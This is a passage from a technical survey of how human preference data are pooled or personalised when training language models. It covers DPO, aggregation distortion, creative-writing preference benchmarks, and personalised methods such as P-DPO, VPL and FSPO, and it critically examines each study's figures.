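The data lose information about how strongly users prefer an answer, because nobody can choose it more than 100% of the time. If the minority preferred the vivid answer by 30 units instead of 3, the plain answer would still win 51.2% of the pooled comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same distortion, in which standard fitting gives weak or uncertain preferences too much influence and strong ones too little, and proposes a different way to combine the choices. Numerical ratings would preserve the strength of preferences if everyone used the scale in the same way.

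A shared ranking also disadvantages minorities. Shirali and colleagues imagine a response that 90% of users slightly favour and the other 10% find offensive. It wins 56% of comparisons, so DPO ranks it first. Developers could give the minority's choices more weight, or train the policy to limit the largest loss for any group. But with a single policy, either change shifts some of the loss to other people. In the plain-or-vivid example, a shared policy trained on the true average utility would write the vivid answer 88% of the time, so 70% of users would usually get the answer they like less.

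The remaining problem is that the policy has no input identifying the user. In the next table, each user's less-liked answer counts as 0 and β stays at 0.1.

| Policy | Majority gets plain | Minority gets vivid | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, trained on pooled choices | 74% | 26% | 0.75 |
| Shared, trained on true average utility | 12% | 88% | 0.88 |
| Separate policy for each group | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 1.60 |

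A shared policy can reach at most 0.9, which it does by always giving everyone the vivid answer. Better aggregation can bring a shared policy closer to 0.9. Going from 0.9 to 1.6 requires information about the user, and only this part of the problem is specific to personalisation.

In one experiment, Shirali and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on dialogue data relabelled to simulate three groups who wanted long, short and medium-length text. They checked how often each model ranked two responses in the order of the groups' average utility. An ordinary reward model did so 89.6% of the time and DPO 67.4%. Training only on labels that all three groups agreed on raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%. The resulting policy comes closer to the average, but it still can't write a long answer for one user and a short answer for another.

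In a test with coffee, the worst-served group fared better when the policy knew something about the user. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people and simulated one comparison per person. They defined six overlapping groups, one containing everyone and the rest based on traits such as age and coffee expertise. They measured distortion by comparing a learned policy with the best fixed mix of coffees for each group. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28. A policy that could see people's group memberships reduced this to 1.08.

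Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so the shared policy was worse than random choice for the worst-served group. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups using a reserved sample of the data, and the benefit could be smaller for groups chosen without it.

The missing information can be about the user's circumstances as well as their tastes. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out that the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking. They used GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 20,000 examples in matched pairs. The two examples in a pair have the same prompt and responses, but different contexts that reverse which response is better. A reward model that ignores the context can't do better than chance on these pairs.

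### Finding hidden groups in anonymous choices

Many preference datasets don't identify who made each choice. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves that it can be impossible to recover groups with different preferences from such data when each person makes only one choice between two responses, even with infinitely many people. Suppose half of users like vividness and the other half dislike it equally strongly. The first half picks the more vivid response with probability σ(t), where t reflects the strength of the preference, and the other half picks it with probability 1 − σ(t). Overall, the more vivid response is chosen 50% of the time whatever the value of t, just as it would be if all users were indifferent.

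Asking each person to pick the best of three responses can distinguish indifferent users from divided ones. For example, users could choose among a plain, a middling and a vivid description of the storm, with vividness scores of −1, 0 and 1. Indifferent users would choose each a third of the time. If half of users give vividness a weight of 2 and the other half −2, users overall would choose the middling description only 1/(1 + e² + e^(−2)) = 12% of the time, and each of the other two 44% of the time.

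A theorem from econometrics generalises this. Given infinitely many people, one choice per person among three or more responses is enough to determine the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features, that the responses vary enough in those features, and that people's tastes don't affect which responses they see. It also doesn't cover some distributions with very extreme tastes.

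Choices between two responses can also work if the data identify which choices came from the same person. Enough varied choices by one person determine that person's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

A smaller change to data collection can show whether users have lasting differences to personalise for. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) suggest asking some people the same question twice. If two different people disagree more often than one person changes their own answer, the excess comes from lasting differences between people. In the plain-or-vivid example, two random users disagree 49.9% of the time, while one user asked twice gives different answers 30.2% of the time. If everyone had the pooled gap of 0.104 instead, both figures would be 49.9%. The test assumes that people judge afresh the second time rather than repeating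 their first answer from memory. Saravanan and colleagues also recommend letting people decline to choose, because a forced choice can hide a lack of preference.

Chidambaram and colleagues also developed EM-DPO, a mixture version of DPO that trains several policies, one for each hidden type of user. Engineers set the number of types, and a simple clustering method makes a first guess at who belongs to which. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

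1. For each labeller, it calculates the probability of belonging to each type, based on how well that type's policy predicts the labeller's choices.
2. It trains each policy with DPO on everyone's choices, weighted by the probability that the labeller belongs to that policy's type.

For example, suppose there are two equally common types of labeller, each with its own policy, and a labeller has made three choices. If the first type's policy gave each choice a probability of 0.8 and the second's gave each 0.4, the likelihoods are 0.8³ = 0.512 and 0.4³ = 0.064. The probability that the labeller belongs to the first type is then 0.512/(0.512 + 0.064) ≈ 89%.

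The gains in accuracy so far are modest. One experiment simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, who each made a single choice. Ordinary DPO predicted the choices of the two opposed groups 53% and 51% of the time. EM-DPO scored 52% and 55% after training on choices between two phrases, and 58% for both groups after training on choices among three. For the third personality, ordinary DPO scored 67% and the three-phrase version of EM-DPO scored 63%. Models trained on large amounts of data labelled with the true groups scored between 71% and 77%, well above EM-DPO.

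Another experiment simulated people from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions per person. EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO for Britain and Pakistan and less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico, but the differences were at most three points. The evaluation used the best-fitting policy for each group, whereas a deployed system would have to work out which policy suits a new user.

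EM-DPO assumes a small number of distinct types of user, although tastes probably vary continuously. MixDPO, a newer variant described in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), instead learns a distribution of how sensitive people's choices are.

### When only one model can be served

Sometimes a developer has to give everyone the same policy because the system knows nothing about its users. Shirali and colleagues add that a shared policy may be better even when personalisation is possible, if a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. In such cases, Borda count is often a reasonable compromise.

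The shared ranking often agrees with average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the two put responses in the same order if users' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. That assumption is plausible when people differ in many small ways, but less so when one group has a strong stake in a particular response, as with the Pell Grant.

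Average utility isn't obviously a better target either. It assumes that a unit of utility is worth the same to everyone, and it can let a few people with very strong preferences decide for the rest, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. If the aim is to avoid large losses, for example, the medium-length summary looks better. Compared with getting their favourites, users who want long or short summaries lose 3 units each, and the remaining users lose nothing. The long summary produces a smaller total loss, but users who want short summaries lose 4 units each.

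The worst-case results only partly support this defence. Borda count's distortion stays bounded when the policy can move freely away from the reference model, but real training keeps the policy close to it, and there the distortion can be far larger. The defence also applies only to systems that can't tell their users apart. As Brodkey and colleagues note, services with user accounts often have custom instructions, settings and saved memories, which a policy could take as input.

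## Creative writing as a test: LiteraryTaste and WritingPreferenceBench

Reward models often predict poorly which of two pieces of creative writing a person will prefer. Readers may want different things, so that no single score can suit them all, or they may largely agree and the model hasn't learned what they agree on. Addressing the first problem requires information about the user, while the second requires better training data or a better model. If researchers confuse the two, a personalised method can look successful only because the pooled baseline it was compared with hadn't learned to recognise good writing.

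A model that fails to predict readers' choices on pairs where they agree hasn't learned their shared taste. If it predicts the majority's choices well but individuals' choices badly, either readers have different tastes or their choices are inconsistent.

### How much 60 readers agreed

For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) paid 60 people $100 each to complete a survey about their reading and then choose between two short passages in each of 100 pairs. Most passages came from old novels, previews of modern fiction, poems, workshop stories and r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts. In 600 of the 2,000 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 wrote one of the passages.

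Three readers judged each pair. Chung and colleagues measured the readers' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.14 and ranged from −0.02 to 0.38 across groups of readers. If readers picked the first and second passages equally often and were never unsure, 0.14 would mean that two readers agreed on 57% of pairs. InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time.

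This low agreement limits any model that doesn't know who is reading. Let p be the share of readers who would choose the first passage in a pair. Two random readers agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + ½(2p − 1)²

If two readers agree on a pair of passages 57% of the time on average, then (2p − 1)² averages 0.14, where p is the share of readers who prefer the first passage. Without information about the reader, the best guess is the more popular passage, which is right with probability ½ + ½|2p − 1|. The average of |2p − 1| can't exceed the square root of 0.14, or 0.37, so even a perfect model of shared taste would predict individual choices at most 69% of the time. A model would need information about the particular reader to do reliably better.

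### What the 75.8% and 67.7% measure

Chung and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry loss to fine-tune ModernBERT, a small language model that encodes text rather than generating it, as a reward model. For each reader, they trained a personal version on 90 of the reader's choices and tested it on the other ten, repeating this until every choice had been in a test set. The personal versions averaged 75.8% accuracy across readers, and about 70% when trained on only 15 choices. They also trained a collective version on the majority choice among each pair's three readers, and it correctly predicted 67.7% of the majority choices on new pairs.

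The first figure is for predicting one person's choices and the second for predicting the majority choice of three people, so the eight-point gap between them does not measure the gain from personalisation. Chung and colleagues did not test the collective model on individual readers' choices, which would have shown how much personal data adds.

The personal figure is probably also too high. Chung and colleagues trained each model for ten rounds, tested it after every round, and reported the best test accuracy. If they picked the best round separately for each test set, as their description suggests, luck could account for much of the result. With random guessing, the best score from ten independent tests of ten pairs each would be about 74% on average. With 200 pairs per test, the size used for the collective model, it would be about 55%. Successive rounds of training give similar models,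 so the real inflation must be smaller, but it affects the personal models far more. The rise from 70% to 75.8% is better evidence that the models learned from each reader's choices, because both figures come from the same procedure.

The results for other methods are less impressive:

| Method | Training data | Choices predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned reward model | One reader's choices | The same reader's | 75.8% |
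| Logistic regression | One reader's choices | The same reader's | 62.4% |
| Fine-tuned reward model with survey answers | Many readers' choices | The same readers' | 54.4% |
| Logistic regression adjusted by survey answers | Many readers' choices | New readers' | 63.4% |
| Fine-tuned reward model | Majority choices | The majority's | 67.7% |

The personal logistic regression's score didn't depend on picking the best round. At 62.4%, it is below the 69% ceiling for a model that doesn't know the reader, so the regression may have learned mostly what readers have in common. The adjusted version in the fourth row starts from one set of weights for everybody and changes them slightly to fit a reader's survey answers. It was about as accurate for readers whose choices it had never seen as the personal regression was for readers it had trained on.

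LiteraryTaste shows that readers choose differently, but it doesn't show how much of that difference a model can use. Each reader judged each pair once, so the data can't separate lasting taste from inconsistency. To measure the value of personal data, researchers could train one model on a reader's own choices and another on other readers' choices, then test both on the same held-out choices from that reader.

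### What readers say they like

The survey asked about reading habits, reasons for reading, favourite genres and the importance of qualities such as rich characters or skilful language. These answers are stated preferences, while the choices between passages are revealed preferences. Stated preferences would be useful for new users because answering a few questions takes less time than making 100 comparisons.

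Readers' survey answers helped predict their choices a little in some cases. When Chung and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini a reader's survey answers, it predicted 61.4% of that reader's choices. It reached the same accuracy with a written profile based on 90 of the reader's choices, and about 56% with five random examples of them. Combining the survey with the profile didn't raise accuracy. Chung and colleagues conclude that stated tastes contain some relevant information, but that it is hard to infer a particular reader's choices from them. They suggest that the survey may have missed important things, that 60 people may be too few to learn from, or that what people say may conflict with what they choose.

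LiteraryTaste also used a language model to identify 13 qualities in the passages, such as suspense, dialogue and vivid sensory imagery, and estimated how much each reader liked each one. Most readers had mild preferences. One reader liked dialogue so much more than everyone else that the analysis put that person in a separate group. The nine members of another group all said they enjoyed crime fiction, mysteries or thrillers, and their choices matched this by favouring suspense.

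The readers also shared some tastes. The majority tended to choose passages with suspense and vivid imagery and reject those with repetition and fragmented sentences. Only six of the 60 readers preferred human-written passages to those by language models.

### Failing where readers agree

WritingPreferenceBench tests shared taste more directly. For *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models answer prompts in 51 categories, including poems, fantasy stories and advertisements but also meeting minutes and product manuals. An automated filter removed responses with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Annotators then scored responses from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative enough to publish and 2 meant competent but predictable.

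WritingPreferenceBench includes a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which response was better and the scores differed by at least one point. This left 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese. In English, the preferred responses scored 2.91 on average and the rejected ones 1.60. The annotators had eight hours of training beforehand, in which they discussed their disagreements. The benchmark therefore measures the shared taste of trained judges, and individual taste can't explain much of a model's failure on it.

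Four standard reward models averaged 52.7%, barely better than guessing. One of them, AceMath, was built for mathematics, but the other three averaged only 53.6%. AceMath's results are identical to those of a much larger model, Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, in seven of the eight English genres, which may be a copying error, though the overall conclusion doesn't depend on it.

Ying and colleagues contrast these results with an accuracy of 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing, but that is the English score of the best such model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the three reasoning reward models averaged about 65% across both languages. Another model of the same size and family scored 56.8% in English and 50.3% in Chinese. The 14 general-purpose language models that also judged the pairs averaged 53.9%. Those that reason step by step did no better than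 the rest, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English. Something about the best model's training clearly helped, but reasoning alone doesn't explain its accuracy.

The length matching was also loose. The preferred English responses averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. A model could therefore gain some accuracy by favouring longer responses.

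### Learning shared taste from votes

The poor results of standard reward models could mean that a single score can't capture literary quality, or that their training data contained too little about it. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for the second explanation in *LitBench*. They trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, treating the story with more upvotes as preferred. On 2,480 newer pairs, a Bradley-Terry model based on Llama 8B picked the more popular story 78% of the time. The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so 73% of the time.

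The results depended heavily on how they built the pairs. A story posted early has more time to collect votes, so they used only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. They also balanced the pairs so that the longer story won no more often than the shorter. A smaller model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65%. When trained on 1.03 million pairs with the timing rule but without the length balancing, it reached 70% and usually preferred the longer story.

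In LitBench, reasoning had the opposite effect from the one Ying and colleagues describe. Reward models that output a judgement directly also reached 78%, but training them to write out reasoning first lowered this to 72%. The two benchmarks differ in their texts, judges and models, so the effect of reasoning on literary judgement remains unsettled. LitBench does show fairly clearly, however, that an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model can learn a good deal of shared taste if its training pairs reflect that taste.

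Predicting a crowd's majority vote is easier than predicting one reader's choice. Suppose 55% of readers prefer story A to story B. A model that predicts A would be right about a random reader 55% of the time, but right about the majority vote of 101 independent readers about 84% of the time.

An experiment with new stories shows a similar gap. Fein and colleagues used OpenAI models to generate 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to select the best and worst story for each prompt. When 46 people compared these, they chose the story rated best 57% of the time and the one rated worst 41%, a modest advantage. The reward model may have transferred imperfectly from Reddit stories to machine-written ones, or readers may have disagreed about the stories. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that their data reflect the consensus of Reddit's users, who tend to be male, educated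 and middle-aged.

Both explanations for reward models' failures therefore seem partly right. The standard models tested on WritingPreferenceBench missed qualities that trained judges agreed on, and better training data can probably fix some of that. Even a perfect model of shared taste would often be wrong about what individuals prefer, as the low agreement in LiteraryTaste implies. Pooling individuals' choices and ranking responses by Borda count doesn't remove that limit.

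### Taste that is hard to put into words

Developers who want to reward good writing could also list criteria for it and have a language model score stories against them. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of shared taste such lists capture. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements from seven fields, including fiction, humour and mathematics. The judgements are decisions people made independently of the study, such as votes, prizes and acceptances by editors.

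For each task, they used automated methods to find criteria that predict the judgements. Programs checked some of these criteria, and a language model scored others, such as whether a story's rhythm holds up when read aloud. They then compared a model that received only these scores with one that also read the texts. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

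On r/WritingPrompts votes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC of the criteria model from 0.607 to 0.665. Spangher and colleagues estimate that searching for more criteria would raise it only to 0.668. The model that read the texts reached 0.79. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the criteria captured 0.165 out of 0.29, or 57% of what could be predicted. Some of the remainder comes from irrelevant cues, such as the topic. After correcting for these, Spangher and colleagues estimate that the criteria missed between 34% and 43%. For stories that editors or judges had picked for best-of lists, there was no gap between the two models.

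The criteria model also ranked machine-written stories higher for escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the text-reading model ranked them higher for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model picked a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, and the text-reading model picked a first-person account with no dialogue. Nobody asked readers to compare these stories. On human-written stories, when the two models picked different ones from the same prompt, the text-reading model's pick was the readers' favourite 1.5 times as often as the criteria model's.

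This is a warning for utility-based personalised methods that describe each user by weights on named dimensions. A weight on "voice", for example, helps only if the system can score voice accurately. The study doesn't measure how much individual readers differ, because Spangher and colleagues model a judgement as three shared parts plus a remainder that combines personal preference with noise.

### Lay readers and experts

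Readers may also fall into groups that share different tastes. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, studied this with 1,471 stories and 101 readers from five earlier datasets. They described each story by 17 measurable features, such as sentence length, vocabulary and changes in mood, and assumed that each reader j has a utility function of the form

U_j(x) = Σ_f w_jf x_f

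where x_f is the value of feature f in story x, and w_jf is the importance of that feature to the reader. In practice they fitted a more flexible model, a random forest, to each reader's choices and used it to estimate which features mattered most.

They then sorted the readers into two clusters without using information about expertise. One cluster, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability, sentence structure and varied vocabulary. The other, mostly critics and professional writers, gave more weight to themes, rhetorical variety and changes in mood. Literature students fell into both.

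Attitudes to machine-written stories also varied widely. In the dataset with the most lay readers, people preferred the machine's text in 57.6% of comparisons. Among literature students the figure was 23%, and in the two datasets judged by experts it was 13.1% and 2.2%.

But the lay readers and the experts mostly read different stories. The lay readers in the first dataset compared film synopses by ordinary people with synopses by a small language model, and one group of experts compared stories from *The New Yorker* with machine-written ones. Features that vary a lot in one set of stories may hardly vary in another, so they could seem more or less important even if the readers had identical tastes. Both groups would have to judge the same stories to separate the effect of the readers from the effect of the texts.

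If the profiles reflect real differences, there is more than one shared taste to learn. The trained annotators behind WritingPreferenceBench and the Reddit voters behind LitBench may have rewarded different things, so a reward model trained on one group's preferences could do badly at predicting the other's.

### Variety in one model's outputs

Preference training can also make a model's responses to the same prompt more alike. This is a separate problem from failing to adapt to differences between users, although both can make a model's writing seem uniform. Suppose a model describes a storm vividly half the time and plainly the other half, whoever is asking. Its output is varied, but readers who want plain prose get it only half the time. A personalised model could always write plainly for them and vividly for others, giving each user what they like with little variety.

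Preference training can reduce variety even if all users have the same taste, because a small β lets the policy concentrate on a few high-scoring responses.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) measured how training methods affect the variety of LLaMA-7B's responses. It compared supervised fine-tuning with PPO, DPO and two related methods, KTO and ORPO. KTO needs only a good or bad label for each response, and ORPO combines supervised and preference training. Each model wrote 16 responses per prompt. On a measure of variety in meaning, every method except ORPO scored lower than supervised fine-tuning.

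But when Janiak and colleagues averaged this measure with two other measures of variety, the methods hardly differed. Raising the sampling temperature, a setting that makes the model's word choices more random, from 0.1 to 1.0 increased variety for all of them. They conclude that adjusting the temperature can largely offset the effect of alignment on variety. Their training data consisted of general instructions and safety examples, so the loss of variety could be larger in fiction, where many good responses are possible.

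### Rewarding creativity for everyone alike

Developers can also change the training objective. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, modified DPO so that pairs with a more creative chosen response count for more. Their method, CrPO, minimises

L = −E[(λ_d·d + λ_n·n + λ_s·s + λ_q·q) · log σ(m)]

where m is the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, as in ordinary DPO. The letters d, n, s and q are scores between 0 and 1 for the chosen response:

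- Diversity (d) is its average distance in meaning from other chosen responses to the same prompt.
- Novelty (n) compares how widely the meanings of its words range with the range in those other responses.
- Surprise (s) is high if another language model finds the text improbable.
- Quality (q) is a score from an existing reward model.

The engineers set the four λ weights, and a weight of zero switches a score off.

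Ismayilzada and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 42,058 pairs of human responses to creativity tests, such as inventing uses for objects or completing sentences. The CrPO models scored higher than plain DPO on most of the creativity measures, with little loss of quality, partly because the study used the same formulas to weight the training and to score the models. In a blind study with people, the version that rewarded diversity, novelty and surprise beat every baseline on overall creativity, and adding the quality score made it slightly worse. The blind study had only 320 comparisons across 20 pairings of models, about 16 each.

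Plain DPO on these pairs produced more novel, diverse and surprising responses than GPT-4o and two other commercial models. Preference training therefore doesn't have to make writing conventional, and much depends on which responses are preferred in the training pairs.

CrPO takes no information about the user, and its weights favour some users' tastes over others'. Suppose half of readers choose the vivid storm description and half the plain one, and only the surprise score is used, which is 0.9 for the vivid text and 0.2 for the plain one. Ordinary DPO would treat the two as equally good. CrPO would settle at σ(m) = 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82% in favour of the vivid version, because it gives the choices of readers who prefer the plain version less than a quarter of the weight it gives the others.

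The training data contained few such disputed pairs, because Ismayilzada and colleagues kept only responses whose creativity ratings fully agreed. They acknowledge that this may hide real differences between raters. Some personalised methods instead let each user decide how creative the model should be.

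## Adding the user to DPO and to the reward model: P-DPO, VPL and FSPO

The most direct way to personalise either baseline is to add information about the user as an input. DPO's policy π(y | x) becomes π(y | x, u) and the reward r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, u), where u is whatever the system knows about the user. The Bradley-Terry model and the losses hardly change. Three methods do this and differ mainly in what u is. P-DPO learns a set of numbers for each user during training, VPL computes a vector from a few of the user's choices, and FSPO puts the choices themselves into the prompt.

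### P-DPO: a learned embedding for each user

A language model first turns each token of a prompt into a vector called an embedding. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) placed extra vectors, which don't correspond to any words, before the prompt's embeddings. Each user has a separate set, usually of ten, which the system looks up by the user's ID. Training adjusts these vectors together with the model so that they steer it towards the responses that user chooses. If the system also has a written profile of the user, the model reads it as ordinary text.

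In the basic version, the embedding of user u is

e_u = e₀ + o_u

where e₀ is common to everyone and o_u is the user's own offset. In another version, each user's embedding is a weighted mix of K shared ones, which needs far fewer numbers when there are many users.

Personalised DPO (P-DPO) then trains on two versions of the DPO loss at once:

L = −E[α log σ(m_u) + (1 − α) log σ(m₀)]

Here m_u is the usual DPO margin when the policy receives the user's own embedding, and m₀ is the margin for the same pair when the policy receives only e₀. The engineers choose α between 0 and 1. If m_u is 1.5, m₀ is 0.3 and α is 0.5, the loss is 0.5 × 0.201 + 0.5 × 0.554 = 0.378.

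The user-specific term fits the embedding to one person's choices. The user-agnostic term trains e₀ on everyone's choices, much as ordinary DPO would. If half of readers prefer the vivid storm description and half prefer the plain one, m₀ settles at zero, but m_u can be positive for both groups. When Li and colleagues dropped the user-agnostic term by setting α to 1, accuracy for known users rose from 91.0% to 93.5%, but accuracy for new users fluctuated widely during training.

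A new user gets e₀, so the model responds roughly as it would after ordinary DPO. To personalise further, engineers would have to collect the user's choices and train a new offset. Li and colleagues didn't try this in their three main experiments.

### What P-DPO gained over ordinary DPO

The first experiment used about 2,300 comparisons of Reddit summaries from each of ten labellers. Li and colleagues replaced the real choices with artificial ones, so that seven labellers always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. On held-out pairs from these labellers, P-DPO's implicit reward picked the preferred summary 91% of the time, against 59% for pooled DPO. For the three who preferred shorter summaries, P-DPO scored 94% and pooled DPO 25%. Both methods trained on the same pairs, so the gain came from knowing which labeller had made each choice. For labellers who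 weren't in the training data, both methods scored 55%.

P-DPO generated empty summaries for the three simulated labellers who preferred short ones. Li and colleagues count this as ideal behaviour, because a simulated user who always prefers the shorter text would like an empty one best. A real person who asks for a short summary still wants some text, so perfectly consistent simulated users reward extremes that real users would reject.

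In the second experiment, GPT-4 simulated six users, each with one instruction, such as to prefer concise answers or to prefer unfriendly ones. The instructions formed three pairs of opposites, and each user supplied between 8,000 and 9,500 comparisons. P-DPO was trained on the users' choices without their instructions. With GPT-4 as the judge, its answers beat pooled DPO's 91% of the time on average. They also beat the starting model's 89% of the time, so pooled DPO had barely improved on the starting model, probably because the opposing choices cancelled out.

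P-DPO won 70% of comparisons with a starting model that had the user's instruction in its prompt. Li and colleagues call this baseline an oracle, but it wasn't trained on these preferences. DPO trained with the instruction in the prompt would have been a fairer baseline, but this experiment didn't include it.

The third experiment did include a baseline of that kind. It used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to various language models, rated the replies and described themselves and what they wanted. Ordinary DPO received the same written profiles as P-DPO, so P-DPO's only advantage was the learned embedding. The three versions of P-DPO had win rates of 62% to 66% against ordinary DPO.

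This result is much weaker evidence than the first two. The test had only 76 samples from 20 people, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points. Ties counted as wins for both sides, so two equally good models would both score above 50%. Ten of the 20 people were new to the model, so P-DPO had no information about them that ordinary DPO lacked, and Li and colleagues reported only combined figures for all 20. A version of P-DPO without the profiles scored 51% on the same 20 people and 65% on a larger sample of 70. GPT-4o judged the responses by playing each user, based on their profile and other choices, so no participant read the new responses.

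The training set had 6,431 comparisons, only a few per participant. This may be why the version with 100 shared embeddings did at least as well as the one with a separate offset for each participant, though the differences are too small to be sure.

### VPL: turning a few choices into a vector

P-DPO can't turn a stranger's choices into an embedding without further training. Variational preference learning (VPL) uses a second network, the encoder, to do this, and it personalises the reward model rather than the policy. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, built it for language models as follows:

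1. A frozen language model converts each response the user has compared, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers.
2. A small network combines the chosen and rejected responses in each pair into one summary.
3. An attention layer, which can give some pairs more weight than others, merges the summaries into a mean and a variance for each entry of the user's vector, z.
4. The system draws z from this distribution, and the reward model scores any new response from the response's own numbers and z.

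The Bradley-Terry model then becomes

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x, z) = σ(r(x, y₁, z) − r(x, y₂, z))

and training maximises

E[log P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x, z)] − λ · KL(q(z | C) ‖ p(z))

where C is the set of the user's earlier choices, q is the encoder's distribution, and p is a fixed or learned bell curve shared by all users. The first term rewards correct predictions of the user's choices. The second, with a weight λ, penalises the encoder for moving far from the shared distribution, which discourages it from memorising details of individual pairs. At test time, the re-implementation in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) sets the variance to zero, so the same choices always give the same vector.

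All users share one encoder and one reward model, so adding a new user requires a few of that user's choices but no further training. In the language experiments, these choices were answers to two to eight questions from a fixed list.

The users were again simulated. Poddar and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored responses for several qualities. One simulated user always chose the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which the two agreed or had no preference. With GPT-2 as the underlying model, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices and the pooled reward model 49.8%. With two more users, one choosing by instruction-following and one by truthfulness, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%.

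If two equally common users disagree about every pair, a pooled model can't do better than 50%. So the 25-point gain shows that the encoder could tell the two users apart, but not how much accuracy pooling loses on ordinary data, where people often agree. When Poddar and colleagues trained both models on the honesty user's choices alone, each scored about 77%. VPL averaged 61.5% across the four users, which suggests that a separate model for each user, trained on that user's roughly 7,500 pairs, would have done better.

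Poddar and colleagues got better evidence about the source of VPL's gain by reversing some of the choices that the encoder received at test time. VPL still beat the pooled model when a quarter of the choices were reversed. When half were reversed, the choices carried no information and the two models did equally well, so VPL's gain depended on information about the user.

Poddar and colleagues trained personalised policies only for simulated robots. In the language experiments, they trained only a reward model. In the robot tasks, different users' scores could have very different scales, because choices between pairs don't fix a common scale. They therefore replaced each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that outcome to others in the dataset. This is the Borda count again, but for one user instead of the whole population.

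### When the reward model ignores the vector

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retested VPL with newer language models and found almost no gain. The next table compares their results with Llama 3.1 8B to the original results with GPT-2. SPL is their own method.

| Simulated users | Pooled, 2024 | VPL, 2024 | Pooled, 2026 | VPL, 2026 | SPL, 2026 |
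|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 49.8% | 74.8% | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four | 53.5% | 61.5% | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

With four users, the encoder produced the same distribution whatever choices it received, and the reward model learned to ignore it. This failure, known as posterior collapse, also occurs in other models with a similar design. Kim and Kim suggest two causes. The first is that long texts and noisy choices make it hard for the encoder to find a useful signal early in training. The second is that the reward model can already predict many choices from the responses alone, and ignoring the user reduces the KL penalty to zero.

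Collapse doesn't fully explain VPL's results in the retest. With two users and a KL weight of 0.000003, the encoder's output varied between users, yet VPL was no more accurate than the pooled model. The retest also differed from the original experiment, because Kim and Kim used small positive KL weights on these data, whereas Poddar and colleagues had set the weight to zero. The pooled model's 62.6% accuracy suggests that the two users agreed on many pairs in the new test, which leaves any personalised method less room to improve.

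For every user, SPL constructs an imaginary opposite who makes the reverse choice on every pair. In a simple test where VPL worked, the encoder's means for a user and their opposite had reversed signs, and the variances were the same. SPL penalises the encoder for departing from this pattern, and also lets the vector's influence on the score vary between users. SPL prevented collapse in every setting Kim and Kim tried, and raised accuracy by about five points with four users but only one point with two.

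Researchers still infer a vector from a few examples. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, use the vector to rescale a small set of weights added to the language model. Without a KL penalty, word overlap with the target responses fell from 0.42 to 0.27 when the system had one example per user. However, they trained on target responses instead of choices between two responses, and they didn't compare their method with DPO or VPL.

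### FSPO: learning from choices in the prompt

Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) puts a user's labelled pairs into the prompt as text, followed by the new question, and has no separate encoder. A language model can make some use of such examples without special training, and FSPO trains it to use them better.

Each training step draws a simulated user, places some of that user's pairs in the prompt, and takes another pair from the same user as the test. The DPO version of the loss is

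L = −E[log σ(m(x, y⁺, y⁻ | C_u))]

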